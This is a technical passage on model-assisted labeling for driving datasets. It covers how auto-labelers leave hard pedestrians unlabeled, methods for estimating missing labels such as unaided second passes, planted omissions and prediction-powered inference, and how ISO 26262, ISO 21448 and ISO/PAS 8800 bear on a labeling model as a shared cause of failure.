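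In one text experiment, the bias exceeded the calculated limit. The team had estimated δ from the first model, and such an estimate can be too low. An estimate for hard pedestrians would have the same weakness and would also require complete labels for comparison.

Whether a model drifts also depends on how a team assembles the training data. In *Context Collapse* (2026), a simple linear model repeatedly retrained on its own noisy answers drifts without limit under one way of collecting data but converges under another. Keeping old hand-made labels helps, but their influence fades as auto-labels accumulate unless people add more. If a dataset starts with 50,000 hand-labeled images and grows to 500,000 through auto-labeling, the hand-labeled share falls from 100% to 10%.

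### Automatic labels followed by human ones

Training on automatic labels often improves detectors. *Enhancing Pseudo-Boxes via Data-Level LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Unsupervised 3D Object Detection* (2025) states that repeated self-training has been proven to improve automatic boxes in several settings and that some methods use dozens of rounds.

In *MonoSOWA*, Skvrna and Neumann (2025) present software that labels vehicles in 3D from ordinary video. It combines an existing image detector with a program that estimates distance, then uses up to 100 frames to work out each vehicle's motion and position. They trained a detector on automatic labels for KITTI-360, a driving dataset with about 44,000 training images, and then fine-tuned it on human labels from the smaller KITTI dataset.

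After fine-tuning on 25% of KITTI's human labels, the detector trained on automatic labels reached an AP of 25.1% on objects of moderate difficulty. A detector trained from scratch on all of KITTI's human labels reached 20.6%. Without fine-tuning, the first detector reached only 6.8%, so it needed some human labels to outperform the second. Raising the share of human labels from 25% to 75% added less than one point.

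The detector with automatic labels had also seen many more images, which probably explains much of its lead. A second experiment takes both kinds of label from the Waymo dataset, but it doesn't remove this advantage. One detector trained on automatic labels for the whole training set before learning from a share of the human labels, while the other saw only the images in that share:

| Share of human labels used | AP with automatic labels first | AP with human labels only |
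|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.4% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 18.1% |
| 10% | 20.7% | 18.5% |
| 15% | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| 100% | not reported | 21.4% |

The automatic labels helped a great deal when human labels were very scarce. Skvrna and Neumann say their method saves 85% of annotation costs for a very small loss of accuracy. But using 15% of the human labels without any automatic labels worked almost as well, so most of that saving doesn't depend on the automatic labels.

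*MonoSOWA* covers only vehicles, which are rigid, common and fairly large. It also trains on automatic labels only once before finishing with human labels, so any gaps in the automatic labels can spread through only one round of training. The method needs no human labels for driving data, but its image detector was trained on COCO, which people labeled.

### Conditions under which self-training helps

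Automatic labels may correct the next model's errors when they are made using information that model doesn't have. Skvrna and Neumann's software uses movement across many frames to label data for a detector that processes one image at a time. A car that is hard to see in one frame may be easy to see two seconds later, so the detector can learn from a label it couldn't have produced itself.

It also helps if training doesn't treat every unlabeled region as background. *Multi-task learning on partially labeled datasets via invariant/equivariant semi-supervised learning* (2026) keeps only pseudo-labels with a score of at least 0.5. Early in training, this leaves many objects without a pseudo-label, so it trains on the positive pseudo-labels and ignores the supposed background in pseudo-labeled images. *Seg2Box* (2025) does something similar with lidar data in which every point already has a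 class label. If a point belongs to a car but no box contains it, training doesn't treat that point as background. This depends on complete point labels, since a pedestrian missing from them would still count as background.

The first labels have to include the objects in question. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) describes a method that searches for label errors by spreading existing labels to similar-looking detections. Compared with other ways of ranking possible errors, it did best on Cityscapes, where the original labels are fairly complete, and worst on KITTI, where it inherited the original labels' bias.

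People can also turn a detector's false alarms into new labels. *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025) describes a search for bio-digesters, plants that make gas from organic waste. Reviewers checked the detector's best candidates and found 149 unlabeled sites in one round and 205 in the next, adding them to a database that started with 203. The detector's mAP rose from 26% to 59%, partly because it also trained on confirmed false alarms. The labels became more complete with each round, but reviewers could add only sites that the detector had proposed.

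### How the average can rise while one kind of object disappears

Hard objects can disappear from the labels without lowering average accuracy, because there are so few of them. Suppose a detector finds 95% of 9,700 ordinary pedestrians and 60% of 300 hard ones, for a total of 9,395. After several rounds with many more images, it finds 97% of the ordinary pedestrians and none of the hard ones. The total is now 9,409, so recall has risen slightly, from 94.0% to 94.1%. If the test labels also omit the hard pedestrians, measured recall is 97%.

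As the training set in the experiment with dogs grew tenfold, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points when most labels were model-made and by 2.4 points when half were, but the predictions also became more skewed toward dogs.

Counting the labels for each class doesn't reliably reveal the loss either. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on a mix of real pictures of clothing and its own output, with noise added to some of that output. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed images of other items into the bag category while making typical bags less typical. A driving dataset could similarly keep its total number of pedestrian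 labels while losing the labels for pedestrians behind vans.

In the same experiment, a run counted as a failure if typical bags had dropped below half their original share by the sixth round. Keeping the risk of failure at 20% appears to have required roughly 72 to 112 new real images in each training set of 128. These numbers come from a very small training set with deliberately added noise, so they don't show what share of real data a detector would need.

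### How many fresh labels it takes

Suppose that in each round, people label a share f of the training images without seeing any proposals, and that they find every hard pedestrian. The recursion becomes

u′ = (1 − f)(1 − c)(1 − a(1 − u))

The fresh labels reduce the gaps by the same factor as reviewers who add a share f of the misses. With a = 0.9, the unlabeled share of the whole training set settles at these values:

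| Share of images with fresh unaided labels | No review | Reviewers add 10% of misses | Reviewers add 50% of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 47% | 9% |
| 10% | 47% | 30% | 8% |
| 20% | 29% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 9% | 8% | 3% |

Even a small share of fresh labels keeps the hard pedestrians from disappearing completely, but without good reviewers many are still missing from the labels. When people label a tenth of the images unaided and nobody reviews the rest, 47% of the hard pedestrians are missing. This rises to 50% if the people labeling unaided miss 5% of them.

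Taori and Hashimoto's formula gives a looser limit than the recursion. In the recursion, a model misses at most ten percentage points more of the hard pedestrians than its labels did, so δ in the formula is ten points. If a fifth of the labels are fresh and nobody reviews the rest, the formula limits the model's miss rate to 50%, while the recursion gives 36%.

The table probably overstates the need for fresh labels if detectors can recognize unlabeled objects that resemble labeled ones. In *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026) studied detectors that were adapting to new surroundings through self-training. Adding human labels for a random 1% to 10% of the new images raised AP by 1.7 to 18.3 points. They also tried ten ways of using the same labels to improve the pseudo-labels, including several meant to recover missed objects, but none consistently beat simply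 training on the human labels.

Those gains are averages, so they don't show whether the detectors recovered any particular kind of object. If people label a random 5% of the images containing the 10,000 pedestrians, they will see only about 15 of the 300 hard ones. Training can repeat these 15 more often, as Arazo and colleagues did with their hand-labeled images, but the detector still has only 15 hard pedestrians to learn from.

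## Ways to keep an independent reference, and what safety standards ask

To find out how many hard-to-detect pedestrians its labels omit, a team needs a reference that the labeling model hasn't influenced. Some methods for improving labels don't provide one. Colored borders for uncertain boxes and CleverLabel's vote corrections work only on objects that already have a box, and software that searches for label errors can only rank objects that some detector has found.

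### A second pass without proposals

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of images without seeing the model's proposals or the existing labels. Any real object they find that isn't in the existing labels is a missing label. This second pass can also be used to estimate how many objects both passes missed.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch carries the mark. If the existing labels contain n₁ objects, the second pass finds n₂, and the overlap is the number in both, the estimated total is

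N = n₁ × n₂ / overlap

In the example with 10,000 pedestrians, 9,813 had labels. Suppose an unaided second pass finds 90% of those (8,832) and 60% of the 187 without labels (112), or 8,944 in all. The formula then gives an estimate of just under 9,940 pedestrians, which implies about 125 missing labels.

The true number is 187, but the formula gives about 125 (187 × 0.6/0.9). It assumes that the second pass finds unlabeled pedestrians as often as labeled ones, but here the second pass finds 60% of the unlabeled pedestrians and 90% of the labeled ones. The rates differ because pedestrians that one pass misses tend to be hard for the other pass too.

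Splitting the pedestrians by difficulty reduces the bias. The second pass would have these two rates if it found 91% of ordinary pedestrians and 26% of hard ones, whether or not they had labels. Applying the formula to each group separately correctly gives 97 missing ordinary pedestrians and 90 missing hard ones. Real groups still contain easier and harder cases, so some bias remains.

The estimate falls further if the people doing the second pass see the existing boxes. They will probably keep nearly all of them, so the overlap is about 9,813 and the estimate equals the number of boxes they add, as if no pedestrians remained unlabeled. They will probably also add fewer boxes. In the cell experiment, seeing suggestions lowered the share of medium dividing cells that the experts marked from 43% to 26%. The same relative drop here would reduce the 112 new pedestrians, and therefore the estimate,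 to 68, little more than a third of the true number.

False boxes push the estimate up. If the second pass labels 20 shadows as pedestrians, the formula adds 22 pedestrians who don't exist, so someone has to check the new boxes before applying the formula.

In the KITTI pedestrian study by Penquitt and colleagues, two search procedures produced 2,833 and 2,099 boxes, and 3,078 remained after merging, so 1,854 were in both. The formula gives a total of 3,207, which leaves about 129 objects that neither procedure found. This estimate is rough because some boxes contained cyclists or other non-pedestrians.

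A second pass takes little time if it covers only a sample. Griffin and colleagues estimate human labeling time at 7 seconds per box, so the 8,944 boxes would take about 17 hours. A sample with 1,000 pedestrians would take less than two hours, but the second pass would find only about 11 new ones. The 95% interval for the share of missing labels would run from about 0.5% to 2.0%. With 10,000 pedestrians, the interval would narrow to between 1.0% and 1.5%, which excludes the true share of 1.87%.

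Hard pedestrians require an even larger sample, because the second pass would find only about two unlabeled hard pedestrians per 1,000 pedestrians. A team can sample more images from streets with many parked vans if it gives those images less weight when calculating the overall share.

### Planted omissions

During normal work, a team can also measure c, the chance that a reviewer adds an object the labeling model missed. Before an image goes to a reviewer, software deletes the boxes around a few pedestrians that the team knows are real. After the review, it counts how many the reviewer restored and puts the others back, so the test doesn't create missing labels. The team can measure undercorrection in the same way by planting wrong classes, shifted boxes and boxes around shadows.

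The pathologists' experiment used this method, but it deleted one in five labels of dividing cells. In routine work, planted errors have to be much rarer, or reviewers will search harder than usual. If one pedestrian in 200 has a deleted box, a reviewer has to check 10,000 pedestrians to produce 50 results. If the reviewer restores 25 of the 50 boxes, the 95% interval for c runs from 36% to 64%. This is enough to identify a reviewer who restores almost no boxes, but not to rank two careful ones. Pooling eight reviewers with this same result narrows the interval to between 45% and 55%.

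The team can then estimate the number of missing labels without a second pass. If reviewers add A real objects that the model missed, and they restore a share c of the planted omissions, the number still missing is

A(1 − c)/c

In the original pedestrian example, reviewers add 187 pedestrians and c is 50%, so 187 are still missing.

This works only if the planted omissions are as hard to notice as the model's own. Suppose reviewers add 70% of the ordinary pedestrians the model misses and 30% of the hard ones, which adds 190 labels and leaves 184 pedestrians unlabeled. If the software deletes boxes at random from the model's proposals, almost 99% of them belong to ordinary pedestrians. Reviewers restore about 70% of the deleted boxes, so the formula gives an estimate of only 83 labels still missing. Planting enough omissions in each group and calculating the groups separately gives the correct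 184.

The second pass can supply more realistic test cases. When it finds a pedestrian that the labeling model missed, the team can send that image to another reviewer with the model's original proposals. But pedestrians that nobody notices can't become test cases, so the measured c is probably still too high for the hardest ones.

### A drone and a car of known size

A different sensor or viewpoint may reveal objects that are hard for both the labeling model and its reviewers to detect. For *Drones as Annotators*, researchers at Purdue University flew a drone 400 feet above an intersection while a car with a lidar drove through it. From above, one vehicle rarely hides another. A detector finds vehicles in the drone's video. Software then transfers their positions to a map of the site and adjusts each bounding box to fit the lidar points.

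Against manual labels, the finished boxes reached an AP of 90.3% in bird's-eye view at an IoU of 0.5. LISO, a method that learns from lidar without human labels, reached 13.5%. Beyond 40 meters, the finished boxes reached 80.3% and LISO 0.0%. The drone helped, but LISO is easier to beat than auto-labelers trained on human labels, such as Waymo's.

The manual labels weren't an independent reference either. The annotators used the drone's detections to help find vehicles, so a vehicle the drone missed was more likely to be missing from both sets of labels.

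The team therefore drove a second car through the intersection. It took the car's size from the manufacturer and calculated its position by matching scans from its own lidar to the map. The table shows how well each set of boxes matched this car in 447 frames:

| Boxes | AP in 3D, IoU 0.5 | AP in 3D, IoU 0.7 | Average position error | Average heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISO | 13.0% | 2.2% | 0.85 m | 14.2° |
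| Drone and lidar | 99.6% | 50.8% | 0.41 m | 3.1° |
| Manual labels | 99.8% | 67.6% | 0.24 m | 1.2° |

People still placed the boxes more accurately, but even their boxes often failed the strict test. An auto-labeler that placed every box perfectly would therefore lose points when scored against the manual labels.

The test provides much less evidence about missed objects, because it used one car and counted only frames in which more than 20 lidar points hit that car. The reference position also depends on the same map as the labels, so the test might not reveal an error in the map. The method requires a drone, a second car with a lidar, and a detailed map, and the team has tried it only on vehicles at one site.

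To test pedestrian detection, a team could have someone carrying a precise satellite receiver step out from behind a parked van many times. The team would know the pedestrian was there even if no person or model had found them, so it could count how often the labeling model, the reviewers and each channel missed the pedestrian. It could also directly count how often several of them missed the pedestrian at once. But a few staged scenes may not resemble the situations in which the channels fail on real roads.

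### Correcting an estimate with a small trusted sample

Prediction-powered inference combines many model-made labels with a few trusted ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average by taking the model's average over all the data and subtracting its average error on the trusted sample:

corrected average = model's average on all images − (model's average on trusted images − true average on trusted images)

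Suppose an auto-labeler counts an average of 2.40 pedestrians per image in 100,000 images. Without its help, people label 400 other random images from the same recordings and count an average of 2.52, while the auto-labeler counts 2.43 in those 400. Its average error is −0.09, so the corrected average for the 100,000 images is 2.40 + 0.09 = 2.49.

The 95% confidence interval is the corrected average plus or minus

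1.96 × √(σ²_error/n + σ²_model/N)

Here n is the number of trusted images and N the number of other images. The two σ² terms are the variances of the auto-labeler's error and of its count. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the count one of 3, the interval runs from 2.45 to 2.53. The 400 trusted images alone would give a much wider interval, from about 2.23 to 2.81. The auto-labels alone would give a narrow but wrong interval, from 2.38 to 2.42.

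Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on datasets that already had true labels, most of which they hid. The method needed 189 trusted labels to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 without predictions. It needed 21 instead of 35 to show that part of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared. When the researchers treated the predictions as true, the confidence interval missed the correct value in every application.

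The savings depend on how closely the predictions follow the true values. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of trusted labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the square of the correlation between the two. In the example with 2.49 pedestrians per image, R² is about 98%, so the auto-labels replace nearly all the hand labeling.

Assisted labels help much less with joint misses, the objects that both channels miss. In the 10,000-pedestrian example, they reveal about nine of the 129 joint misses. If joint misses are scattered across images, the correlation between measured and true joint misses per image is about 0.26, so R² is about 7%. A team would then need almost as many trusted labels as it would with no assisted labels.

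The trusted labels also have to be complete. If a team combines the existing labels with a second pass that found 60% of the 187 unlabeled pedestrians, 75 are still unlabeled. Even with a very large sample, the corrected joint miss rate would be about 0.81% instead of 1.29%, though that is still far more realistic than the measured 0.09%.

The basic method assumes that the trusted images are a random sample and that the auto-labeler hasn't trained on them. If it has, it will probably make fewer errors on them than on other images, and the correction will be too small.

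*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight for the predictions, where one gives the original method and zero ignores the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. With large samples, choosing the weight from the data should never give a worse result than using the trusted labels alone.

With small samples, adding a model's predictions can make an estimate worse. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that for normally distributed data, *PPI++* improves the estimate only if the correlation between the predictions and the trusted labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. With 102 trusted images, that is 0.1. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) adds that a model can be accurate on most of the data and fail systematically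 on the rest, as a labeling model with a blind spot does, and that using more of its predictions can then make an estimate worse.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes using several imperfect measurements when trusted labels are too expensive or hard to get. This approach could be risky for driving data because several labeling models may miss the same pedestrians.

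### Auto-labeling above a threshold

Prediction-powered inference corrects an estimate but leaves the labels unchanged. Threshold-based auto-labeling instead tries to limit the errors in the labels themselves. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, studied a procedure modeled on commercial systems:

1. People label a random starting batch and a separate random validation set.
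2. A model trains on the starting batch and assigns a class and a confidence score to every remaining item.
3. Software finds the lowest score above which the model's error on the validation set, plus a safety margin, stays within a chosen limit. The model's answers above that score become labels.
4. People label some of the remaining items, the model trains again, and the cycle continues.

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested this on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes, with an error limit of 10% and up to 10,000 human labels for training:

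| Validation images | Safety margin | Error in auto-labels | Share of images auto-labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | With or without | None made | 0% |
| 6,000 | No | 14.2% | 17.3% |
| 6,000 | Yes | 10.6% | 10.2% |
| 10,000 | No | 13.4% | 43.8% |
| 10,000 | Yes | 9.0% | 32.2% |

Of the versions that produced labels, only the last kept the error below the limit, and it needed 10,000 validation labels to auto-label a third of the images. The procedure worked better on film reviews, which had only two classes. With 1,000 validation labels, a 5% error limit and a safety margin, it labeled 70% of the reviews with an error of 1.6%. In theory, halving the permitted excess error takes about four times as many validation labels. *Pearls from Pebbles* (2024) reports that learning a better confidence score increases the share of data a model can label within the same limit.

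The mathematical guarantee assumes that every validation label is correct. Suppose a model mislabels 8 of every 100 items, and the validation labels contain the same mistake on 5 of those 8. The measured error is then 3%, and the model's labels pass a 5% limit. Validation labels are especially likely to share the model's mistakes when reviewers made them from that model's proposals.

Object detection poses a further problem because the procedure was designed for items that each need one label. If each proposed box is an item, the procedure can limit the share of boxes that are wrong, but it doesn't count a missed pedestrian, who has no box. A stricter limit could leave more pedestrians unlabeled, as happened when Griffin and colleagues raised the confidence cutoff. A team could instead treat each image as an item and check whether every pedestrian in it has a box. Annotators would then have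 to search each validation image completely, without the model's help.

### Shared causes in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. According to ISO's summary, part 9 of the 2018 edition sets requirements for analyzing dependent failures. Dependent failures include common-cause and cascading failures. Ansys, an engineering software company, defines a cascading failure in the *ISO 26262 Definitions* section of its manual as one in which the failure of one element makes others fail.

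Independence also affects how strict the requirements are. The standard has four safety levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. As Ansys explains, developers can divide a safety requirement between redundant elements to lower the level that applies to them, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. If a team justifies lower levels for its camera and lidar detectors this way, a shared gap in their labels weakens the justification.

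Under ISO 26262, a labeling model's blind spot could count as the root cause of a common-cause failure. But ISO says the standard doesn't address the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. A detector trained on incomplete labels has no broken part, so an engineer could argue that the pedestrians it misses fall outside the standard, even though two channels miss them for the same reason.

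ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, including hazards from a system that works as designed but doesn't perform well enough. Missed pedestrians of this kind fit more naturally under it than under ISO 26262. A team that analyzes dependent failures only under ISO 26262 and perception performance only under ISO 21448 could overlook a dependence between the performance limits of two channels.

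*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how the standards fit together, using the example of a vehicle's traffic sign detector that has several parallel channels. Hawkins belongs to the British committee that mirrors the ISO group for these standards. In his example, safety analyses under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 lead to measurable requirements, such as detecting a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 meters.

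If labels are missing, a detector can pass such a test without meeting the requirement. Suppose 3% of the frames with a stop sign have no label for it, and the detector misses the sign in all of them. If its true detection rate is 93%, the measured rate will be 96%.

### Label quality in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. Its clause on data includes a section on dataset safety analysis. The August 2024 draft also has a clause on confidence in the software tools used during development. An auto-labeler is arguably such a tool, since its errors can pass into every model trained on its labels.

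*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by a team at the chip company Qualcomm, describes the data requirements in more detail. The specification lists nine properties that a dataset should have: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Missing labels most clearly affect completeness and correctness.

"Independence" here means preventing information from leaking between datasets. The Qualcomm team's examples of leakage are putting neighboring video frames into both the training and test sets, or recording both sets on the same streets. A team could separate its recordings perfectly and still label both sets with the same model. But the definition also refers to data sources and collection methods, so an engineer could argue that it should cover the labeling model.

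The specification also recommends safety analyses of a dataset's requirements, design and implementation. The Qualcomm team discusses methods including the hazard and operability study, in which engineers apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a process. For labeling, they might use "no" to ask what happens when the labeling model proposes no box for a pedestrian. Engineers can also use a fault tree to trace a failure, such as two channels missing the same pedestrian, back to possible causes, including the labels the channels share.

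A dataset can meet its requirements and still lack labels for some objects. In one of the Qualcomm team's examples, a dataset must have at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. But an image with boxes for only nine of its ten road users could count as annotated, so a dataset could pass without a label for any pedestrian behind a van. Another example calls for labels on pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden, which would exclude many pedestrians who are hard to detect by design.

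It isn't clear from public material whether any of the three standards mentions labels proposed by a model. ISO's summary of ISO 26262-9 and the headings of ISO/PAS 8800 don't mention them, but both are too brief to rule out a mention in the clauses. The title of ISO 21448 is even less informative. The Qualcomm team discusses errors in auto-labels but doesn't attribute those remarks to the specification. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a more general standard on data quality, gives guidance on labeling training data, but its summary doesn't mention model-proposed labels either.

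### Recording a shared labeling model as a common cause

Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs* describes an analysis that starts from initiators (the shared causes), coupling factors (what connects the elements to the cause) and propagation paths (how the fault spreads). Embitel's *How Important is Dependent Failure Analysis in ISO 26262* adds that engineers have to explain why they chose the elements. Under these descriptions, a safety engineer could treat a labeling model as a common cause, and existing worksheets have most of the necessary fields.

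A checklist of causes of dependent failures may not include labeling. *DFA failure initiators*, from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, begins with shared resources such as software libraries. The camera and lidar detectors share the labeling model only through their training data, so an engineer who looks only for shared parts in the vehicle will miss it. The project tells users to extend the list when they need other initiators, so the engineer can add the labeling model.

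An entry for the 10,000-pedestrian example could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Elements | Camera detector and lidar detector |
| Reason for choosing them | The vehicle relies on each to find pedestrians that the other misses |
| Initiator | The labeling model rarely proposes boxes for pedestrians who are mostly hidden |
| Coupling factor | Both detectors train on labels made from its proposals, and so does the test set's reference |
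| Propagation path | The model proposes no box, the reviewer adds none, and both detectors learn to treat the pedestrian as background |
| Possible effect | Both detectors miss 1.29% of pedestrians, while the test reports 0.09% |
| Checks | Unaided second pass on a random sample; planted omissions, counted separately for hard pedestrians |
| Measures | Unaided labels for the test set and for one detector's training data |
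| Evidence to keep | Original proposals, finished labels, unaided labels, and the estimated missing share with its interval |
| Reasons to repeat the analysis | A new labeling model, confidence cutoff, labeling rule or review procedure |

The entry should cover the test labels separately from the training labels. Labeling training data without model assistance can reduce the misses shared by the model and the labels, but finding those that remain requires test data that was also labeled without assistance.

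The engineer also has to trace where the labeling model came from. Two channels may use labels from different suppliers whose models were both trained on COCO, or one channel's current labeling model may have been trained on the other channel's old labels. If the camera detector's output supplies the labels for the lidar detector, the camera detector's misses cause misses in the lidar detector. This is closer to a cascading failure, so the engineer would record it on the cascading-failure part of the worksheet.
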